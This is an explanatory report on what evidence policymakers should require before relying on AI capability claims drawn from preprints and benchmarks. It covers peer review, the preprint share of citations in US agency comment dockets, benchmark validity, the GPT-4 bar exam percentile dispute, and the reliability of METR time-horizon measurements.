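# What evidence policymakers should require for AI capability claims from preprints

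## Preprints and benchmarks in AI policymaking

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system, or AI in general, can or cannot do, such as that a model can pass a bar examination or that no model can run a small business unaided. Legislators and regulators encounter these claims in testimony, expert reports and the comments that companies and advocacy groups file on draft rules. Many of the claims rest on preprints, research papers released before or without peer review, and many of those preprints report scores on narrow tests. An official who wants to use one has to know whether anyone competent has checked the paper and whether its test measures something relevant to the decision. Peer review helps with the first question but much less with the second.

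### Preprints and peer review

Researchers upload preprints themselves to a public server, which in computer science is usually arXiv, founded in 1991. According to *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the server does only basic screening, for plagiarism or offensive content, and typically posts the paper within a few days. It does not check whether the results are correct. A preprint may be under review at a conference, recently rejected from one, or a company's technical report that was never meant for submission.

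In peer review, a journal or conference sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who advise on whether to accept it. They ask whether the method suits the question, whether the conclusions follow from the reported results, and whether the paper adds anything new, which counts heavily in computer science. They do not usually rerun the experiments or get access to a company's unreleased model. They also do not ask whether a result would hold for next year's systems or for the task a policymaker has in mind.

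Reviewers also disagree a good deal. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached different verdicts on 23% of the papers, and that about half of the accepted list would change if the conference ran the process again. Both figures can be true because most of the committees' agreement is on papers that both reject. For example, if each committee accepts 25 papers in 100 and they differ on 23, each has accepted 11 or 12 that the other rejected, which is nearly half of its 25. The experiment measured consistency, not how often reviewers catch real errors. Still, it makes a rejection, or a missing acceptance, weak evidence against any particular paper.

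AI researchers have strong reasons to post preprints before peer review. Selective computer science conferences typically accept between 10% and 30% of submissions, and researchers whose paper is rejected must wait several months for the next deadline. Sutton and Gong (2017) call this cycle "conference ping-pong". Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction, nine of whom described preprinting as a norm of their community. Interviewees also mentioned career pressure and the fear that a rival would publish first. Suh, Bang and Han (2025) note in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* that large technology firms announce major results in preprints, partly to shape the public story and attract staff, while journal review can take from six months to two years.

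The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote under a mandate from governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Although the report is not a journal article, it received more scrutiny than most conference papers. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a consolidated version.

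### Four terms for reading a test result

Much of the evidence for capability claims comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might consist of 200 past questions from a tax-accounting exam, with one point for each correct answer. A model that answers 160 of them correctly scores 80%.

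That figure means little without a baseline to compare it with. The model looks like an expert if second-year students working without books average 60%, but like a trainee if practising accountants with their usual software average 95%. Both are human baselines, and neither is misleading as long as the paper states the conditions. A claim that AI makes people more capable needs a counterfactual baseline instead, which is what the same people could do without the system, for example with only an internet search.

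Elicitation means the prompts, tools, settings and computing power that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. The imaginary model might score 80% when it has to answer at once, and 92% with a calculator and room to work through each problem. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models spend more computing power on intermediate steps has brought particularly big gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A low score after weak elicitation is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot do something.

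Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If past tax exams and their answer keys were on the web when the developer gathered its data, the model may be reproducing those answers. A drop from 80% on the old questions to 55% on equally hard ones written after the data was gathered would be a warning sign.

Peer review catches some of these problems better than others. A good referee will notice a missing baseline and may object to low-effort elicitation, but will find contamination hard to detect without being able to search the training data. A referee can also approve a sound paper on the tax examination without believing that the model could do an accountant's job. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

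### How much preprint evidence reaches regulators

The best count so far concerns the United States, where federal agencies must invite public comment on most proposed rules and consider what they receive. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), itself a preprint, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues assembled 40 federal dockets on AI. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. They included only dockets to which the government had later responded with a document such as guidance or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the team dropped submissions under two pages, mass-campaign duplicates and supplementary attachments. Their regression table lists only 26 dockets, so some of the 40 apparently contributed no usable comments. The sample represents long, mostly organised submissions, so it is weak evidence of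 what ordinary citizens write.

A language model then extracted the citations, with precision and recall of roughly 80% to 90% when checked against comments the researchers had annotated by hand. The researchers recorded each research paper's status on the day the comment was filed, so a paper that passed review a month later still counts as a preprint. By that definition, 1,867 of the 4,451 citations to research (41.9%) were to preprints. The raw share ranged from 26.4% among trade associations and coalitions to 51.0% among civil society groups, but after adjusting for comment length and repeated comments from the same organisation, the researchers found no reliable differences between types of commenter.

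In the same data, preprints made up about 7% of the commenters' 26,540 citations. More than half (14,403) were to websites, and only 5,364 were to research articles.

Counting each preprint once, Tran and colleagues found 921, of which 401, or 43.5%, later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The remaining 56.5% is not a failure rate, because many of the preprints were recent, and a paper posted a few months before the count had hardly had time to pass review. Statisticians call such data right-censored because observation stops before the event may have happened. Other fields show the same pattern. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, a 2026 paper, matched the titles of preprints from 2023 to 2025 and found that 47% of those in biology, 41% in medicine and 17% in the social sciences had already reached a journal. It treats those figures as likely underestimates, since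 titles often change in revision. Some preprints are also never submitted to a journal or conference, so no reviewer has rejected them.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) offer a fairer long-run comparison in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*. They traced 141,961 computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017, using data they collected in 2019, so even the newest had had more than a year to be published. They found that 66% had appeared in a reviewed venue under the same title, and another 11% under a new one. Tran and colleagues compare their 43.5% with a publication rate of "up to 66%", but they credit that figure to Sutton and Gong, who instead measured the share of published conference papers that also had a copy on arXiv. That share was 23% across top computer science conferences in 2017, and over 60% in machine learning and theoretical computer science. The error doesn't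 affect the argument about time lags, but it shows how one paper can quote another's percentage accurately and still misstate what it measures.

When business commenters cited research by their own organisation, 64.1% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 48.6% for civil society groups and 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on 75 of 117 citations, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 72%, and Tran and colleagues present it as exploratory. Those 75 were a tenth of the 748 research works that business commenters cited, so the figure does not mean that companies mostly cite their own unreviewed work. Universities cited their own research far more often than businesses did, in 40.3% of cases. Still, when a company supports a claim with its own paper, the chances are better than even that the paper has not yet passed outside peer review.

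### A trend in academic papers, not in government documents

Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne as evidence that reliance on preprints is growing. They describe it as finding that preprint citation "in AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. These figures almost certainly describe academic publications rather than government documents. An earlier paper by Suh and different co-authors covers the same decade and much the same regions, and it sets out the method. Suh and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for items with the keywords "AI" and "policy", and counted those that cited at least one arXiv preprint. They state that the analysis does not focus on official policy documents or government publications.

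Their yearly tables still show a steep rise. In the United States, the share rose from 2.8% in 2015 to a peak of 50.4% in 2023, then fell to 37.8% in 2024. Over the decade, it rose from 4.8% to 38.4% in Europe and from zero to 42.2% in South Korea. (The running text gives 48.1% for Europe in 2024, but the table's counts, 633 of 1,647 papers, give 38.4%.) The keywords may also have matched some purely technical papers, which cite arXiv constantly, because in machine learning a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

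The unit of counting matters as much as the corpus. Suh and colleagues measured the share of papers with any arXiv reference, whereas the 41.9% from the public comments is a share of citations. If every paper in a set cited 50 works, one of them an arXiv preprint, the first method would give 100% and the second 2%. The closeness of 40% and 41.9%, which Tran and colleagues treat as agreement, is therefore a coincidence. The figures support only the modest conclusion that academics who write about AI and policy cite preprints much more often than they did in 2015. Neither study counted how often governments cite preprints in their own documents.

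### Cited, relied on, decisive

A citation also doesn't show that the cited work affected policy. Three levels of influence are worth distinguishing, because each needs a different kind of record as evidence.

| Level | Meaning | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | The paper appears in a document on the way to a decision | A footnote in a comment, a hearing transcript, an agency report |
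| Relied on | Officials give the finding as a reason for what they decided | The agency's published explanation of its rule, or an impact assessment that uses the paper's numbers |
| Decisive | Without the finding, officials would have decided otherwise | Drafts from before and after the paper arrived, internal memos, officials' own accounts |

The public-comment data show only what outsiders submitted to agencies. Tran and colleagues say that they do not know what effect the citations had on regulators, and that many of the dockets have not led to a regulation.

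Even when an agency cites a source, that source may not have influenced its decision. Tran and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of agency citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject. Love argues that they acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court. He studied citations to comments, not research papers, and an unchanged text does not rule out reliance, since a good study may give an agency reason to keep what it had drafted. But his findings are still a strong reason not to treat a citation as proof of influence. Suh and colleagues therefore go too far when they take citations of preprints in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and a federal risk-management framework as a signal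 of "institutional trust".

Citations can also understate a preprint's influence. An adviser may brief a minister on a preprint that decides the minister's position, even though no policy document ever cites it.

### Whether "peer-reviewed work only" is workable

Officials have reason to refuse to read preprints unfiltered, and the case for such a rule has become stronger because preprint servers are struggling with machine-written text. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* reports that a recent study found nearly 150,000 "hallucinated" references, or citations of works that do not exist, in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Cohen (2026), who directs the social science server SocArXiv, reports that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators.

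The rule works poorly, though, as a condition for admitting evidence. It would exclude 42% of the research citations in the public comments, including 401 papers that later passed peer review. Those papers would have been inadmissible when they were cited and become admissible only after review, even though most revisions between a preprint and its published version are minor, as Zhou and colleagues note. If the rule covered only research, a company could avoid it by putting the same finding in a blog post, and websites already supply more than half of all citations. If it covered everything except laws and government documents, about a tenth of the citations would remain as outside evidence.

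Under a reviewed-only rule, unreviewed results would still reach policymakers through reviewed papers, because journals increasingly cite uncurated preprints, according to *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026). The rule could also exclude correct dissenting papers. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a literature in which AI systems do the reviewing and screen out some correct papers that disagree with them. In that model, a summary of all preprints stays correct over a wider range of conditions than a summary of accepted papers. Finally, the rule would limit officials to studies of models that developers have since replaced.

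A narrower rule can work. Since October 2025, after a surge of AI-generated submissions, arXiv has refused computer science review articles and position papers that have not already passed peer review. Readers of such papers depend heavily on the writer's judgement, so a second opinion is worth requiring. But if an experiment's tasks, outputs and scoring are public, an agency can have someone check it within weeks, whether or not a journal has reviewed it. For experiments, officials would do better to record the paper's review status on the day they use it and ask for the tasks, baseline and elicitation behind the score.

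## How a test score becomes a general claim

An official who knows the tasks, baseline and elicitation method behind a score must still decide what the score supports. Getting from a model's answers to a policy takes five inferences: from answers on single items to an average score, from the score to an ability, from the ability to performance at real work, from one model's performance to a claim about "AI", and from that claim to a conclusion about what government should do. Each inference needs its own evidence, and each tends to lose a qualifier as a result passes from a paper's methods section to its abstract, then to a press release, a news story and testimony.

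### From answers to an average score

An average score needs a scoring rule that marks right answers as right and a margin of error. GPQA is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, notes that Anthropic reported a GPQA score of 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. That score comes from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. If those questions are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error is the square root of 0.87 × 0.13 / 198, or about 2.4 percentage points. The 95% interval, which press releases rarely include, then runs from about 82% to 92%, so a rival model at 85% might be just as good.

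A model can also have the higher average while scoring lower on most tasks. Suppose model A scores 95 on one task and 60 on each of four others, while model B scores 50 on the first task and 65 on each of the rest. A leads by 67 to 62 on average, but B scores higher on four of the five tasks and would have the higher average if the first task were removed.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, measured how often leads on real leaderboards are this fragile. The target was the phrase "state of the art", meaning the best result so far, which often appears in more than 30% of abstracts at major AI conferences. Oh took ten public leaderboards, covering language, speech, vision, video, tabular data and time series, and compared the top models on each in pairs. In every pair, the model with the better average faced three tests:

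- It had to win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its average lead, divided by the standard deviation of that lead across tasks, had to exceed 0.2, a conventional threshold for a small effect.
- Reversing the order had to require removing more than a fifth of the tasks.

The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, to 75% on a time-series leaderboard. Across all 1,702 pairs, it was 52%, which fits Oh's summary of "more than half". But on the two general language-model leaderboards, which matter most for AI policy, the rates were 39% and 44%. On MMLU, the problem was worst among the top ten models, and it did not shrink as Oh raised the number of subjects from 7 to 57.

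Failing one test out of three is easy, and Oh does not treat it as disproof. The results are a reason to doubt a small lead by one company's or country's model over another's. They matter much less to whether any model can do a given task.

### From a score to an ability

The next inference needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well benchmark papers establish it. The Oxford-led team began with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model reduced them to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers chose and coded 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

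Most of the papers (78%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. About a third compared the models with a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The questions came solely from readily available datasets in 12% of the papers, and partly from them in another 27%.

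Those percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. All of these papers had passed peer review at a selective conference, so a rule that admitted only reviewed work would not have excluded any of them.

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), proposes three questions for officials who have to judge capability claims: what is being claimed, what was tested, and does the test support the claim? Answering the first question means distinguishing things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence. A high score on arithmetic problems is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

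To answer the third question, the brief lists five types of validity. It treats construct validity as one of the five, whereas Bean and colleagues use the term for all of them.

| Type | What to ask | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | GPQA has no medicine or engineering, so it cannot represent "science" |
| Criterion | Do scores track an accepted standard? | GPQA scores should rise and fall with marks on real graduate exams |
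| Construct | Does the test measure the ability and not something else? | A model solves a problem but loses the mark for a badly formatted answer |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Problems from a no-calculator exam use convenient numbers, and a model that solves them may fail with larger ones |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | A hospital takes a high GPQA score for medical expertise and relies on the model's advice |

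Salaudeen and colleagues apply the scheme to three claims based on GPQA. They find reasonable support for the claim that a high-scoring model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences. The claim that it can answer specialist questions across the sciences needs more evidence, including other fields and open-ended questions. They find little support for the claim that it has general reasoning ability. They call their scoring subjective, and the last claim could still be true, since other tests might show that the same model reasons well. Anthropic listed its 87% under the label "graduate-level reasoning", which omits that the model was answering multiple-choice science questions.

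### From an ability to real work, "AI" and policy

A model may have an ability and still do a job badly, because the job also involves missing information, difficult clients and mistakes that cost money. The best evidence that a model can do the job is a trial on the work itself. Benchmarks seldom come close to this. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a plain-language request, while 41% used at least some artificial tasks. Time horizons are one attempt to get closer to real work. They express ability as the length of task that a model completes half the time.

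A statement about "AI" leaves out the model's name, its version and the date, and this omission sometimes starts in the paper's abstract rather than in news coverage. One success shows that some AI system can do the task under the conditions of the test. A claim about AI in general needs results from several current models, including the cheaper ones that a public agency might buy.

The policy conclusion depends on facts that no benchmark contains, including the harm errors would cause, who would bear it, and what people would use instead. But scores can carry legal weight. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as Reuel explains, benchmarks are among the indicators for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings its developer extra obligations. Salaudeen and colleagues write that officials are already making high-stakes decisions based on questionable readings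 of benchmarks. They name no decision that a misread score changed, so their brief shows only that such errors could happen. Their main proposal is still sensible. Developers would have to state which capability claims their tests support, and why, before a system is used in a critical area such as healthcare.

### The bar exam case

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with a test result that became a general claim within days. Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Illinois Tech's Chicago-Kent College of Law, and three co-authors had given the model the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test used by many US states. Chicago-Kent's *Just the Beginning* describes the release of their preprint as part of the launch event. Two of the four worked at Casetext, a legal AI company.

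Half the marks on the bar exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essay questions and two longer practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024, journal version) reports that GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 68% for the average student. For the written parts, the researchers gave the model one sub-question at a time, and two of the paper's authors graded the answers, which averaged 4.2 out of 6. GPT-4's total was 297 points out of 400, and no state using the exam requires more than 273 to pass.

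The origin of the 90th-percentile figure is uncertain. One possible source is a footnote in an early draft of the paper, which stated that the combined score would be "approaching the 90th percentile" on a chart from a recent exam. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a score of 298 points and a percentile of "~90th", but cites no source for the percentile. Its abstract describes the result as "around the top 10% of test takers".

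Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the chart used to calculate GPT-4's percentile. The most likely candidates came from Illinois, which published percentiles until 2019. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower, with a median of about 264 in February compared with 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4's score of 298 with the scores of other groups of test-takers.

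| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because the examiners do not publish score distributions for first-time takers. Martínez assumed a bell curve around their official average and inferred its width from New York's pass rate. On that curve, 62% of first-time takers score below GPT-4, and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Excluding those who failed leaves 69 of every 100 takers, and 31 of those 69, or 45%, scored below GPT-4. The paper's abstract gives 48%, but its own table lists that figure for a score of 300. The 15th percentile for the written parts is less certain, because it also assumes that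 anyone who falls short on one part fails the exam.

Martínez also questioned the marks for the written answers, because the graders had neither the official rubric nor the examiners' training and at first knew whose answers they were marking. The multiple-choice score was almost the same in the repeat (75.6%) as in the original (75.7%). Better prompting would have raised it, since GPT-4 scored 71% with a bare prompt and 80% with a tailored one that included worked examples. The conclusion that GPT-4 passed also holds, because only very large errors in the essay marks could erase a margin of 28 points. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected the lower percentile.

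Other qualifiers were lost as the result was repeated. OpenAI's abstract described GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". Katz and colleagues warned that it might invent sources or misread facts, and recommended keeping a human in the loop. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release issued the day after the launch, omitted both cautions. It presented the result as proof that an AI program can "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans", extending an exam result to legal work. It also paired the 90th percentile with a score of 75%, which was for the multiple-choice half alone.

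Journalists were more careful than the university in at least one case. The ABA Journal headline *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* kept the word "nearing", which the university had dropped. A Forbes headline that Martínez cites described GPT-4 as beating 90% of "lawyers trying to pass the bar", although people still trying to pass are not yet lawyers. In the bar examiners' own magazine, Oranje wrongly described the 90th percentile as a score on the multiple-choice section. The Stanford brief on overclaiming opens by quoting OpenAI's phrase "human-level performance" without the caveat that came just before it.

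The claim reached at least one official document in a weaker form. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in his 2023 year-end report on the federal judiciary that, according to law professors, AI apparently can "even pass the bar exam", as quoted by SHRM, a human-resources association. He referred to "AI" in general, without naming a model or date, but he kept the hedge and repeated only the part of the finding that has held up. A brief search found no hearing transcript or official document that repeats the 90th percentile figure, and no policy based on it. In the terms of the previous section, the case reached "cited" and, as far as the record shows, went no further.

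Martínez posted the critique as a preprint in May 2023, two months after the launch. The original paper did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until April 2024, so an official who read preprints could have corrected the percentile almost a year before one who waited for journals.

These figures don't describe current systems, which are far more capable than GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87% of GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions correctly, and newer models have since overtaken it. So although the old percentile was too high for GPT-4, it understates what AI can do now.

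### What benchmarks are good for

The same case shows why officials should keep using benchmarks. Martínez could buy the multiple-choice questions, test GPT-4 on them 50 times and compare the result with the original to a tenth of a percentage point. Few kinds of evidence about AI are this easy to check. A field trial in law firms would provide better evidence about legal work, but it would take months, and nobody could repeat it under identical conditions.

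Fixed tests also allow comparisons between models over time. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Katz and colleagues recorded 34% for an early version of GPT-3, 49% for ChatGPT and 76% for GPT-4. Because the questions and scoring stayed the same, the rise is informative even to a reader who doubts that the exam measures legal skill. Benchmarks can also support forecasts. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI used results from much smaller models to predict GPT-4's pass rate on most of a set of short programming problems, and the predictions were largely accurate.

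These advantages are most useful for supporting modest claims. A claim such as "this model answers more of these questions than last year's model did" usually needs only the scores, a margin of error and a check for contamination.

### How a benchmark expires

A test can lose its ability to show even which of two models is better. *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), describes this loss with a simple formula. A question's power to tell models apart is φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked into training data or become something developers optimise for. The function φ peaks when difficulty equals capability. A question that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, doesn't show which is better. As c rises, the useful questions are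 increasingly the hardest ones, which few experts can write.

The formula is an assumption rather than a finding, and the paper's data on the scarcity of such experts come from micro1, a platform that sells their labour. The pattern is familiar, though. Models overtook the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within 18 months of its release. Leakage also happens. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public test suite, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left that benchmark out of its results.

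SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of coding ability, tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software, using automated tests to check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that this benchmark, too, had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by the research group Epoch AI (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automated tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so nobody can recover the true score by simply subtracting a few points. A small gain near the top of the scale might reflect better programming, better recall of published fixes, or better guesses about what a faulty test will accept.

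Some old scores on a retired benchmark are still useful. A rise from 10% to 50% may reflect real progress, provided that leaked questions do not account for most of it. But before relying on a recent score, an official should find out whether the benchmark's makers or main users still stand by it, and whether the model does as well on newer problems of the same kind.

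## Task coverage and the time-horizon studies

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, devised the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it estimates that a model succeeds half the time. Unlike a percentage score, the scale has no upper limit, and a legislator can picture a five-hour task more easily than a score of 80% on a coding benchmark. But "five-hour tasks" could be taken to mean any work that takes a person five hours. Whether a horizon can support such a broad claim depends on task coverage, which is how well the tested tasks represent the full range of work the claim describes.

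### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in a preprint then called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) later retitled it *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which describes the tests better. The original suite had 170 tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin counts 66 single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems that take at least eight hours. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026.

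METR first times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model, and asks them to work quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three engineers take 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is 76 minutes and the ordinary average is 110. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

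Next, the model attempts each task, usually six times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The number α reflects how strong the model is, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

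Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same curve predicts success on 86% of attempts at 16-minute tasks and 35% at 256-minute tasks. Setting p to 0.8 makes the left side about 1.39 and gives an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. The 99% horizon is under 40 seconds. Two lobbyists could therefore cite the same curve, one to claim that the model can do two-hour tasks and the other to claim that half-hour tasks are too long for it.

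The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model may succeed every time on some tasks of a given length and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If repeated runs of a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A user whose model has failed a task will therefore often gain little by running it again.

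METR fits the curve without release dates, then plots each model's horizon against its release date. In the original paper, the best models had horizons of around 50 minutes, and that figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### From a comment letter to a campaign

METR sent this result to the US government on 15 March 2025, four days before it announced the paper, after the White House invited comments for an AI Action Plan it was preparing. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) described "forthcoming research" in which the horizon had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes. If the trend continued, METR wrote, AI systems would handle month-long tasks "at or above the level of human experts" within five years.

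That passage doesn't mention software, and it describes the 50% success rate only as "a given level of reliability". An official reading it in March 2025 could reasonably have pictured an AI system dependably doing a month of any expert's work, and the paper that might have corrected this impression was not yet public. METR's researchers knew the limits of their study and published most of them within the week, so it was METR's own letter, rather than a journalist's account, that left out the qualifiers.

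The comment's recommendations were more cautious than the forecast. Among other things, METR proposed that NIST, the government's standards institute, lead work on how developers should measure dangerous capabilities, including the ability to work alone over long periods. The dispute over the trend is a good reason to measure these capabilities more carefully.

The comment shows only that METR cited the finding to officials. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart also helped prompt calls for a slowdown from Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and from US Senator Bernie Sanders. That is plausible, but these calls are advocacy, and Nguyen and Fithian point to no government decision that relied on the time horizon.

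### The limits its co-author listed

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, complained that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. His example was Claude Opus 4.5, which had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

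The interval is wide because the suite had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from the same period, counted only 14 in the range that mattered for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could move a horizon noticeably. The problem was worse for stronger models: in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take that figure literally. By May 2026, METR was warning on its own chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

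Those intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and showed that other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%. Officials therefore can't tell which of two models is more capable from a one-fifth difference in their horizons.

Kwa's second warning was about which tasks the studies cover. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. As a rough illustration, dividing Opus 4.5's horizon by those factors gives three to seven minutes. Much office work consists of clicking through forms and programs on a screen, so a claim about "office tasks" based on the software figure could overstate the horizon by a factor of 40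 or more.

He also rejected the idea that an employer can hand over every task shorter than a model's horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are costly and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the human effort, since the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix. To learn how much time a model saves, researchers have to record how long people spend prompting it, waiting and checking its output. METR attempted something closer to this in a separate trial with software developers.

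### Reliability above 50%

Many government uses would need the higher success rates, where the horizon data are weakest. METR's original curve has only two adjustable numbers for each model, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the range separately. Kwa points out that better performance on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. Reanalysts disagree about whether the published 80% figures are too low or too high. Some of METR's alternative curves raised them by up to 100%, while *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts them about ten times too high.

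Nobody can estimate a time horizon at 99% reliability from the present data. Kwa thinks it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. Elementary statistics gives the same number. A system with a true failure rate of 1% will complete 300 independent tasks without a failure only about 5% of the time, so a clean run of 300 is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. For 98% reliability, the equivalent is about 150 tasks. The tasks have to be different because repeated runs of one task usually give the same result. Fewer than 1% of them can be faulty, or the faulty tasks will obscure the system's true failure rate.

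### Witkin's critique

Nathan Witkin doubts that the graph measures anything useful. His first objection is that the tasks are too tidy. METR scores them automatically, and they rarely involve other people, scarce resources, a changing situation or a heavy penalty for one mistake. METR had already said this, and had rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

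He has a good case for printing the two results side by side, but the 30% figure is out of date because it describes models from early 2025 or before. METR still finds that models do worse on messy tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Witkin's second objection is contamination. METR acknowledges that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied the 97 middle-length tasks, have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR used. He found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. He concludes that almost two thirds of the tasks carried some risk of contamination, but 21 of 35 families is 60%, and because families differ in size, the share of tasks may be different. His count also doesn't establish which solutions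 the models had learned.

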